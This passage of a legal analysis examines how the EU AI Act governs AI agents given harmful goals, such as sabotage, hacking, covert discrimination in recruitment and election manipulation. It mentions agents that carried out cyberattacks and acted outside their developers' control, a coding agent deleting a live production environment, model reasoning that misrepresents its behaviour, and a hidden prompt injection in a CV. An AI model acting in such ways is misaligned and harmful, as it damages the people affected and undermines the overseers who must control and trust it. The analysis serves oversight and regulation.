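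The exemption nevertheless relies at first on the provider's honesty. A company that secretly instructed its agent to discriminate could register it as a harmless document sorter. That classification would be wrong if the agent actually filtered people out. Authorities can reclassify the system and penalise a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but they would first have to notice that the description was false.

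### Why sabotage and hacking agents fall outside

An AI agent built to sabotage a power grid may not count as high-risk under Annex III. For critical infrastructure, the annex covers only AI systems that the provider intends as "safety components" in managing and operating digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Union rewrote the definition of this term in July 2026. A safety component must now be part of a product or AI system, and either its purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or its "failure or malfunctioning" would have to endanger them.

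The sabotage agent satisfies neither alternative. It is an intruder, not a component, and its purpose is to cause the danger that a safety component prevents. The second alternative at first looks more promising, since the agent certainly endangers people. However, the danger comes from the agent working as intended, and if it failed, everyone would be safer. The definition was written for a useful machine that breaks down. (Recital 55 gives the same reason for listing critical infrastructure: the failure of such a system could put lives at risk on a large scale.)

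The European Commission's draft limits the category in two ways. The category covers only systems for use by an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical, which excludes systems for use by a group of saboteurs. It also excludes systems that serve only cybersecurity purposes, such as a decoy that attracts and neutralises attackers. On this reading, neither an AI that attacks the grid's computers nor one that defends them is high-risk, but a system that controls the fire alarms in a critical operator's data centre is. The draft is two months older than the new definition, so the Commission may still have to revise this part.

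The rules for AI that the electricity company itself uses give the grid some protection. An AI system that the company uses to shut down equipment before it overheats is high-risk from the start, and it remains high-risk if an employee or outside attacker instructs it to let the equipment burn. The Act therefore requires the system's provider to build in safeguards, but it imposes no high-risk duties on the person who built an attacking agent elsewhere.

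A general hacking agent is even further from Annex III's list, which has no entry for breaking into computers, stealing data or writing malicious software. The digital infrastructure entry has the same "safety component" condition as the electricity entry. The most similar lawful product is a coding agent, which writes and runs programs and may have access to a company's servers. Nannini and colleagues list the Act's transparency rules and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, among the rules that apply to coding agents, but they do not list high-risk status. If OpenAI had sold the agents from case 4 as coding assistants, their ability to attack Hugging Face would not have made them high-risk.

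Lawmakers could reasonably leave plainly criminal tools, such as sabotage agents, to criminal law, because high-risk status would allow providers to sell them after meeting the requirements. The gap matters more for general-purpose agents, which have lawful uses but can also carry out attacks. Requirements on design and testing could prevent some of that harm, but under Annex III an agent's ability to hack does not trigger these requirements.

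### Recruitment and elections

Case 3 is the clearest high-risk case. Annex III, point 4(a), covers recruitment and selection, and Nannini and colleagues place agents that screen CVs and rank candidates in this category. The agent profiles applicants, so the Article 6(3) exemption does not apply. The agent's secret instruction does not affect this classification, so the Act would impose the same requirements on the provider of an honest recruitment agent with the same functions.

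The ban in Article 5(1)(g) might also apply, depending on how the agent works out an applicant's ethnic origin. It prohibits systems that categorise individuals from their biometric data to infer their race, among other characteristics. An agent that analyses faces in video interviews could breach it, but one that guesses from names and places of birth would not, because it does not use biometric data. Other EU law forbids the discrimination in both cases.

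The high-risk rules require the provider to complete a conformity assessment before selling the agent, but for recruitment systems the provider normally carries out this assessment itself. A provider that wrote the secret instruction would therefore be assessing its own wrongdoing. The assessment is more likely to help reveal the instruction if an employee or customer added it without the provider's knowledge, because the documentation and testing give an investigator something to compare with the agent's behaviour.

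The transition rules leave another gap. Under the European Union's amendment, high-risk systems already on the market when the new requirements begin must comply only if their design later changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling copies of the same type. A recruitment agent first sold in November 2027 could remain outside the requirements for years. The amendment's recitals refer to systems "lawfully" placed on the market, so the exemption may not cover an agent designed to discriminate. It is less clear whether adding one sentence to an existing agent's instructions would count as a significant change in its design.

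An agent meant to sway an election is also high-risk, because Annex III, point 8(b), covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or people's voting behaviour. According to the European Commission, voting behaviour includes whether people vote at all, and a system does not need to succeed in influencing it to be covered. A chatbot that argues for a candidate is therefore high-risk, while one that neutrally gives polling times is not. Tools for organising a campaign are also outside the category if voters are not directly exposed to their output.

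An agent told to keep one party's supporters at home by lying about the date of the vote seems to meet this definition. Yet the Commission's draft describes the high-risk rules as intended for systems used legitimately, and assigns election manipulation and foreign interference to other EU laws, including those on political advertising and online platforms. The wording of point 8(b) does not make this distinction, so a covert operator would still formally be required to complete a conformity assessment. That requirement could help an authority, because a missing assessment is much easier to prove than the effect of a lie on an election, but it would not stop an operator who never intended to comply.

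The manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a) might apply instead. The agent's lies would distort voters' behaviour, but a lost vote is not obviously a "significant harm" of the physical, psychological or economic kinds that the 2025 guidelines describe. The ban would more easily cover agents that threaten voters or incite violence.

### General-purpose agents and the draft guidelines

In all these examples the agent has a particular purpose, but many commercial agents are advertised for almost anything. The same product can book a flight, sort job applications or draft messages to voters. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid high-risk status simply by describing its agent's purpose in terms outside Annex III, or whether authorities can look at how people actually use the agent.

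In May 2026, the European Commission proposed that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This would apply particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The exclusion would have to be clear and concrete in all the provider's materials, including its contracts, usage policy, advertising and technical documentation. A disclaimer would not be enough if the provider's other materials promoted the excluded use. For example, a provider could not rely on terms of service that ban using its agent for recruitment if its website showed the agent ranking CVs.

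Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft as much-needed clarity. The draft removes the easiest way for providers to avoid responsibility and judges them on evidence they control. But it does not solve the problem of destructive agents, because a provider has to exclude only the uses that the Act already treats as high-risk. The company in case 1 does not have to mention sabotage or hacking to avoid the high-risk classification. A careful provider could exclude recruitment, credit scoring, elections and the other listed uses throughout its materials, and its agent would stay outside the high-risk rules even if it were very good at breaking into computers.

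A provider that fails to exclude recruitment from its agent's uses might make the agent high-risk by accident. The provider must then also manage risks from foreseeable misuse, and some of the resulting safeguards might stop a user with a destructive goal. But that would be a side effect of the agent's possible use in offices, and the provider could end it by rewriting its documents to exclude recruitment. The draft also concerns AI systems, so if the person in case 1 paid only for access to a model and supplied the agent program separately, the draft would not make the model itself high-risk.

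The European Commission appears not to have adopted final guidelines on high-risk classification by early December 2026. Its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page describes the text as a draft and gives 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. Even then they will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The draft's rule on general-purpose systems is open to challenge because the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, while the draft sometimes infers a purpose from what the provider has failed to exclude.

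### When someone changes an agent's purpose

Article 25 makes a distributor, importer, deployer or "other third party" the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one so that it remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The last situation expressly includes general-purpose systems. If the company in case 3 took an office assistant whose provider had clearly excluded recruitment and set it to screen applicants, the company would become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

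The law firm DLA Piper (2026) goes further and argues that the user of a general-purpose system, not its original provider, defines its intended purpose in the regulatory sense. This matches how people use agents, since the user supplies the goal, but it fits less well with the Act's definition, which refers to the provider's intention. The two are compatible if Article 25 first makes the user a provider, whose intention then counts. It is still difficult to distinguish a change of purpose from mere misuse. A company that screens every applicant with an office assistant has presumably changed the assistant's purpose, but it is much less clear that a manager who pastes in one CV has. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may draw this line.

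Under Article 25, a user who turns an office assistant into a CV screener becomes a provider with extensive duties, but oddly, one who turns it into a saboteur does not, because sabotage is not a listed high-risk use. Article 25 therefore imposes no duties on the person in case 1, even though they changed the agent's purpose.

The result could be different for someone who uses an agent in their spare time to manipulate a local election, since that use is listed as high-risk. The exclusion for private use exempts only deployers, and Article 25 also covers any "other third party". A hobbyist who is not a deployer might therefore become a provider by changing a general-purpose agent's purpose. The same phrase could cover an outsider who hijacks an agent with hidden instructions to influence voters. But it would be strange to require a conformity assessment from a hijacker, and a court might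 well decide that Article 25 applies only to people with more control over the system than a temporary intrusion gives them.

Under the European Union's amended Article 25(2), the original provider stops being the provider of the specific system whose purpose has changed. It normally has to help the new provider comply by supplying technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. But it has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Clear exclusions therefore help a provider avoid high-risk status under the draft guidelines and free it from having to help anyone who ignores the exclusions.

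Article 25's transfer of provider duties is fair when a known company knowingly repurposes an agent, because that company chose the use and can be held responsible for it. The transfer works badly when the new provider is anonymous. If a covert group turns a commercial assistant into an election-manipulation agent, the duties pass to a group that authorities may never identify. The original provider would keep any duties it has as the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, since Article 25 transfers only those for the AI system.

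## Human oversight and risk management for high-risk agents

The recruitment agent in case 3 belongs to a high-risk category, so from December 2027 its provider will have to design it for safe use and its deployer will have to supervise it. Most of these duties are in Articles 9 (risk management), 12 (logs), 14 (human oversight), 15 (accuracy and robustness) and 26 (deployers) of the AI Act. They give people who want to prevent harm the means to do so, but in case 3 the people in charge of the agent want it to discriminate.

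Suppose the agent receives 100 applications for a job. For each one, it reads the CV, looks up the applicant's professional profile, compares both with the job's requirements, and sends an invitation or a rejection. That makes about 400 steps, and a recruiter who checked every one would gain little from using the agent.

### What the provider must build in

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so an agent that sends rejections by itself needs more oversight than one that only suggests a ranking. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. The provider must enable the overseer to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

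| What the overseer must be able to do | Example for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | See that the rejection rate has doubled since last week |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Receive a warning after approving 30 rejections in two minutes |
| Interpret the output correctly | See which evidence led to a low score |
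| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Halt the agent before it sends more emails |

An agent's output is hard to interpret because a score may depend on something the agent read 50 steps earlier. The agent can explain its output, but Gardhouse and colleagues cite research showing that a model's stated reasoning does not always match the reasoning behind its behaviour.

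Stopping a recruitment agent is easy, but defining a "safe state" for it is harder. If a recruiter stops it halfway through, it may already have emailed decisions to 50 applicants, and nobody can unsend those emails. A stop button therefore works best when the agent prepares important actions and waits for approval. The agent could read and score applications alone but need a person's consent to reject anyone. Even then, a recruiter with 90 rejections to approve may click through without checking them. Article 14 requires the provider to help the overseer stay aware of this tendency, but it does not require the provider to show that the overseer resists it.

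### What passes to the deployer

The deployer oversees the system day to day. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the authority and the provider or distributor.

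Gardhouse and colleagues consider these duties too light for deployers, who are closest to what the agent does and choose its tools and permissions. In their reading, the Act does not clearly require deployers to implement the provider's oversight measures. This criticism is right about complex measures, such as a monitoring team or a second system that checks the first, if the provider only recommends them. It is less convincing for simple measures. If the instructions require a recruiter to approve each rejection, a company that switches off this step breaches Article 26 because it is not using the agent in accordance with the instructions. The deployer's obligations therefore depend largely on how precisely the provider writes the instructions.

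### Managing risk over hundreds of steps

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks from the intended use, evaluate the risks from that use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and add any risks that appear in data collected after the sale. It must then adopt measures to reduce these risks and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it set in advance. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and in practice the provider makes this judgement first.

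An accuracy threshold for single steps can be misleading for an agent. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being correct and errors are independent, about a third of 400-step runs will contain at least one error (1 − 0.999^400 ≈ 33%). Real errors are not independent, since a wrong note in the agent's memory can affect every later decision. A sensible test would therefore measure complete runs, including how often the agent notices and corrects its own mistakes.

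Foreseeable misuse matters most for harmful objectives. A customer who wants to discriminate is easy to foresee, but the AI Act is inconsistent about what the provider must do in response. Article 9(2)(d) requires measures only against risks from the intended use, while Article 9(5) refers to reducing all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated, including those from misuse. The broader reading is more plausible because evaluating misuse and then ignoring it would have little point, and because Article 14 expressly directs human oversight at misuse too.

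Even on the broader reading, *Recital 65* does not require providers to give a system specific additional training to address foreseeable misuse, although it encourages them to consider doing so. The provider of the recruitment agent could instead add a filter that blocks instructions mentioning ethnic origin, but a customer could evade it by telling the agent to reject people who attended certain schools. A better safeguard would be to test the agent regularly with pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name and apparent origin, because this shows what the agent does however the customer has worded the instruction.

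The definition of foreseeable misuse in Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system* also includes misuse from interaction with other AI systems, so the provider should consider that the instruction might come from another agent, such as one that manages the whole personnel department.

### Logs and robustness

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the times of each use and the identity of the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification, so the provider of a recruitment agent must work out what to record.

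To reconstruct an agent's 400 steps, a log would need to show more than final scores. It would need to record which documents the agent read, which tools it used, what a person approved and, above all, which instructions it was following at the time. Article 12 does not mention instructions, but a new instruction can create a risk without any change to the code. A provider that left instructions out would therefore struggle to argue that its logs served their purpose.

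Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers can use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this (European Commission, *Article 15*). For example, a recruitment agent that loses access to its database halfway through scoring applicants should pause instead of scoring the rest without their records.

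The system must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use or output. For example, an applicant might hide the sentence "rank this candidate first" in white text on a CV. Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise the article for listing older attacks, such as corrupting training data, but not hidden instructions like this one. The omission probably matters little in law, since the general duty to resist unauthorised interference is broad enough to cover them, but it matters more to an engineer who uses the list to decide what to test.

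None of this helps against the secret instruction in case 3. The company is not an unauthorised third party, and an agent that rejects every member of one ethnic group is consistent. It may also be accurate if the provider measures accuracy against the company's past decisions and the company has always discriminated.

### When the overseer set the goal

Articles 14 and 26 require the overseer to be competent, but not to be independent of whoever set the agent's goal. In case 3, the company can therefore use the oversight tools to enforce the exclusion. If the agent invites someone from the excluded group, the company will see the invitation as an anomaly. It can override the decision, use the logs to find out why the instruction failed, and write a more effective one.

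For certain biometric identification systems, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. A similar rule for rejecting job applicants would force a manager who wants to discriminate to involve or deceive a second person, but the Act does not extend the requirement to recruitment. Even for biometrics, both people can work for the same deployer.

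The duty to suspend use is also badly worded for this case, because it applies when use *in accordance with the instructions* may create a risk. If the company bought the agent from an honest provider, the risk comes from ignoring the instructions. The company has then breached Article 26 but has arguably not triggered the duty to suspend use and inform the authority.

How much the rules still help depends on how many people know about the secret instruction. If one manager added it, the recruiter who oversees the agent may be honest. That recruiter must have the training to notice anomalies and the authority to intervene, and might ask why qualified applicants keep failing. Article 87 of the Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches. But the company chooses the overseer, and Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own staff. Agents also reduce the number of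 people who could object, because a company that wants to discriminate can now instruct the agent and employ fewer recruiters, when it once had to tell its recruiters to do it.

Logs are most useful when someone other than the wrongdoer holds them. If the provider runs the agent on its own servers, it may have a record of the instruction that the company cannot delete, but a company that runs the agent itself controls the evidence. The company must keep the logs for six months, and destroying them earlier would be a separate breach, but an applicant may not suspect discrimination until after that period. Article 18 requires the provider to keep its technical documentation for ten years, but this describes the product as sold, not what a particular customer typed in.

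Applicants have a right to know that a high-risk system was involved. If its decision significantly affects them, they can also ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role. A dishonest company can invent an explanation, so these explanations are more useful when many applicants compare them or when the logs contradict a false one.

#### Who checks the provider

Outside assessment would be the most obvious remedy, but the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control", without an independent assessment body, for seven of the eight high-risk areas in Annex III, including recruitment. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies.

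This is a useful discipline for an honest provider, and it may lead to the paired tests that expose a customer's misuse. If the company in case 3 commissioned the agent and runs it under its own name, the same company writes the secret instruction, judges the risk acceptable, appoints the overseer, keeps the logs and certifies the result. An instruction that amounts to a substantial modification would require a new assessment, which the company would also carry out.

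The company also does not have to assess the agent's impact on fundamental rights before using it, because Article 27 does not cover private employers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the article requires this assessment mainly of public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that assess creditworthiness or insurance risks.

EU law has moved slightly towards making bias easier to find. Under the amendment adopted in July 2026, deployers may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An honest personnel department could use this permission to find what a manager had done, but the amendment expressly does not require deployers to look for bias. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also, if they have a reason to ask, request documentation through the market surveillance authority,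 which must respond without undue delay.

The European Commission could close part of this gap without new legislation. Article 43(6) allows it to require independent assessment for the other high-risk areas through a delegated act, after considering how well internal control works and whether enough qualified assessors exist. An outside assessor could still miss an instruction that the company adds after the visit, so the assessor would help most by checking that the logs record instructions and that nobody can alter the logs unnoticed.

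### Do the duties suit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that, even with an honest overseer, Articles 9, 14 and 15 suit systems with fixed tasks better than agents. Accuracy has to be measured against a right answer, such as the labels on photographs when a system recognises objects. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has no single correct answer, because it has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness more promising, but the Act describes it mostly as resistance to technical faults. An agent whose objective shifts over time, or that pursues its goal in an unintended way, may have no fault that a backup system could fix.

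They see Article 9 as a partial remedy because it applies throughout the system's life. They object that it covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, which may leave out harm from unforeseen interactions. This objection seems a little harsh, because Article 9 also requires the provider to evaluate risks that emerge from data collected after the sale, so an unforeseen failure becomes a known risk once it appears in that data. This does little for the people harmed by the first failure, and an agent can do a lot of damage in one run.

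Gardhouse and Oueslati's strongest criticism is of Article 14, which relies on a person being able to follow what the system is doing and halt or reverse it in time. An automatic shutdown needs a trigger defined in advance, and reversal needs a safe state to return to. They give the example of Kiro, an Amazon coding agent that deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage. A stop button would have helped only if someone had pressed it before the deletion.

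Some of these problems are not specific to agents. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 that affect high-risk systems in general.

Nannini and colleagues argue instead that the Act's requirements already address the risks of agents in principle, and that technical standards can turn those requirements into workable rules. For example, the Act requires oversight to match a system's autonomy, so a standard could require more oversight of an agent that acts without approval. They also want limits on an agent's permissions to be enforced outside the language model, where prompts cannot remove them. A recruitment agent that lacks the technical ability to send rejections, for instance, could not send one whatever prompt it received.

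Yet Nannini and colleagues also conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The two sides agree on much of the technical problem but differ on whether it is a defect in the law or in the product. If nobody can oversee a particular agent effectively, Article 14 can still work by keeping that agent out of recruitment. This is a good answer for high-risk uses, provided authorities are willing to enforce it. If they instead accept a nominal stop button, the criticism will prove correct in practice.

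#### The unfinished standards

Harmonised standards are voluntary technical specifications. A provider that follows one whose reference the EU has published is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards for the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues describe where the main drafts stood in early 2026.

| Draft standard | Subject | Stage in early 2026 |
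|---|---|---|
| prEN 18286 | Quality management | Public enquiry completed in January |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Working draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logs, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14) | Working draft |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Working draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Working draft |
| prEN 18283 | Bias management | Working draft |

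Because the working drafts were confidential, Nannini and colleagues inferred much of their expected content from the Act's requirements. They do report that the risk management draft takes a system's autonomy and adaptiveness into account. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that six of the most delayed drafts could go straight to publication after a positive vote at the enquiry stage, aiming for the last quarter of 2026. The delays were one of the European Union's main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers a guideline on human oversight.

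Finished standards may still leave providers a lot of freedom. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the standard on accuracy gives metrics and methods but no minimum accuracy that a system must reach before it is sold. For case 3, the most useful standard would require providers to log every change of instructions and to run paired tests after the sale, though a dishonest provider could still skip the tests.

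### Oversight of current agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the best survey of what developers now provide, shows that many still have much left to do. It documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, with 45 items of information on each. The team relied on public material and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents. They asked the companies for corrections but received substantive comments on only four agents.

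The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had their own safety document, rather than one for the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Articles 9 and 15 apply to the whole system, but a model's test results do not show what happens once it has tools, memory and access to a company's email.

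Controls were more common than safety results. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the agents, but four others that act autonomously had no documented stop option. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. Ten agents provided detailed records of their actions with visible reasoning. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached their limit.

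HubSpot's Breeze agents show how oversight designed into a product can be lost in use. By default, the person who sets up an agent has to approve its actions, but agents triggered by an event, such as a database change, can run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues add that the platform cannot foresee every use and that its business customer cannot inspect the underlying model. Articles 14 and 26 divide responsibility for oversight between these two parties.

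A customer who has to supervise one of these agents would often have little public information about it. But these figures do not show that 25 developers did no safety testing. They also do not show that the developers would break the law, since the high-risk rules do not apply yet and many of the agents may never be high-risk. The index leaves out specialised products, so an agent sold only for recruitment would not appear in it.

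Better controls may not be enough, because the most advanced models are getting harder to oversee, as the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Scale also makes oversight difficult. Even the investigators in case 4 needed AI agents to help them read the transcripts, and a recruiter with other work to do would probably need similar help to follow an agent through thousands of applications. Article 14 allows overseers to use suitable tools but requires effective oversight by natural persons. It is unsettled whether someone who reads only another AI's summary meets that requirement.

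## Duties on the makers of the most capable models

The high-risk rules depend on what an agent is for, and they leave its supervision to people who may share its harmful goal. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models instead apply to the company that made the model, whatever goal a user later gives it, and do not rely on those people for supervision. They are strictest for models that pose "systemic risk". They therefore matter most for the developers in cases 1 and 2, where a private person and a group of fraudsters used the developers' models for harmful purposes.

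### When a model poses systemic risk

The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and their customers.

Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act relies on a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes high-impact capabilities if training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The July 2026 amendment left this number unchanged. For a standard large language model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximate formula:

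C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters would cross the threshold after training on about 24 trillion tokens.

A provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot base this argument on its own safeguards because, in the Commission's view, a model that refuses dangerous requests still poses the underlying risk, and the refusals only help manage it. This rule is sensible for agents because refusals sometimes fail.

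Compute can also greatly understate the capabilities of a distilled model, which is a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, because the guidelines do not count the compute used to train the larger model.

The Commission can designate such models individually, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced in the AI Act Explorer) include a model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can access. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment that also considers the number of users. According to the Commission, autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A model that needed little compute but works well as an agent could therefore face the same duties as the largest models.

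A model with high-impact capabilities is legally subject to the duties even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. But under the guidelines, only the compute thresholds currently trigger a provider's duty to notify the Commission, so the Commission has to find models below those thresholds itself.

Most criticism of the threshold has been that it covers too many models. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Covering so many models is a real problem for the AI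 Office, which has limited staff. But a higher threshold would exempt models that are somewhat less capable than the best but can still run a fraud or break into a company.

### The four duties in Article 55

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out what the provider of a model with systemic risk must do. It must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
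- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The word "use" brings harmful objectives within the provider's duties, because a provider has to consider what its customers might do with the model, including things its terms of service forbid. The Act otherwise contains little about deliberate misuse, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Code of Practice requires much more.

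Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code gives a provider a presumption of conformity with Article 55, but under the Commission's guidelines only harmonised standards have that effect. A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties. It must explain how it meets them, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and it can expect more requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

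Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the person in case 1 rents one of these older models, its provider may not yet have to meet Article 55 in full.

### How the Code manages risk

The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, sets out a process for meeting these duties. A provider must complete this process before placing a model on the market, and must then keep the assessment current for as long as the model is available.

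#### Identifying the risks

The provider first searches broadly for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to consider what the model can do, such as operate autonomously, plan far ahead and use tools. It also considers the model's tendencies, which in the Code's list include colluding with other AI systems and "lawlessness", meaning acting without reasonable regard to legal duties that a person in the same position would have. Finally, it considers circumstances such as the level of human oversight and how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards.

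Whatever this search turns up, the provider must always assess four specified risks.

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, including by making such weapons easier to obtain or more destructive |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
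| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

#### Testing the model with tools

For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, then tests whether the model could do what they require of it. A model can break into a server when given a command line and several hours, even if it looks harmless as a chatbot that only answers questions. The Code therefore requires "elicitation", which means drawing out the most the model can do. Testers might give it better tools, more computing time or additional training.

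The tests must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model in each scenario. They must also reflect how customers will probably use the model, including the tools and the surrounding program. This covers products the provider plans and those it knows others have built on similar models, unless it can exclude a similar use. A provider could hardly claim ignorance of free agent programs like the one in case 1, given how widely people use them. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) used Auto-GPT, the program behind ChaosGPT, as an example of a use that model providers have to consider.

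Testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the testing of models from eight developers with the Code's requirements. The comparison includes cyberattack tests with flexible limits on how much text the model could produce while working.

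#### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The provider compares the results with risk tiers it defined in advance, which must be measurable and based on capabilities. For cyber offence, one tier might be the ability to find and exploit an unknown flaw in a well-defended network without human help. The provider must add a safety margin in case the tests underestimated the model or users get around its safeguards. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a cycle that repeats until every identified risk is acceptable.

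One weakness is that the provider decides what "acceptable" means. It has to justify its tiers in a document that the AI Office receives unredacted, which makes it harder to relax them after a promising model has exceeded the acceptable level. But two providers can test equally dangerous models, set different tiers and reach opposite decisions while both follow the Code.

#### Safeguards and monitoring

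The Code gives examples of safeguards without requiring any particular one. A provider can filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor its inputs and outputs, or limit access to vetted customers. It can also support agent-specific techniques, such as identifiers that show which model an agent runs on. The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as attempts to trick the model or train away its refusals.

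After release, the provider gathers information on how people use the model. Suggested methods include user reports, log analysis, and searches of public forums and known malware. The provider must also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version and, in most cases, to a version with minimal safeguards. If the model gains new tools or customers start using it in materially different ways, the provider may have to revise its risk report to the AI Office. It normally revises the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

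Someone inside the company has to be responsible for these duties. The Code separates the people who own a risk from those who oversee, monitor and check its management. In large companies, the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives providers a detailed checklist for dividing these roles.

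### Harmful objectives outside the four risks

ChaosGPT fits the four specified risks surprisingly well, since it had an interest in nuclear bombs and a goal of manipulating humanity. Case 4 is relevant to two of them, because the agents carried out real cyberattacks and acted outside their developers' control.

More ordinary harmful goals fit these categories poorly. An agent could stalk a former partner, publish lies about a neighbour, wipe the computers of a small shop or help someone build a conventional bomb. None of these acts is a large-scale, sophisticated cyberattack or distorts the behaviour of a large population. The recruitment agent in case 3 rejects people without manipulating them.

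The provider's broader search for risks can still cover these harms, since its examples include risks to non-discrimination, privacy and economic security. But the provider has to treat a risk found this way as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. Discrimination in recruitment probably doesn't meet the first condition, because a much weaker model can reject applicants by surname.

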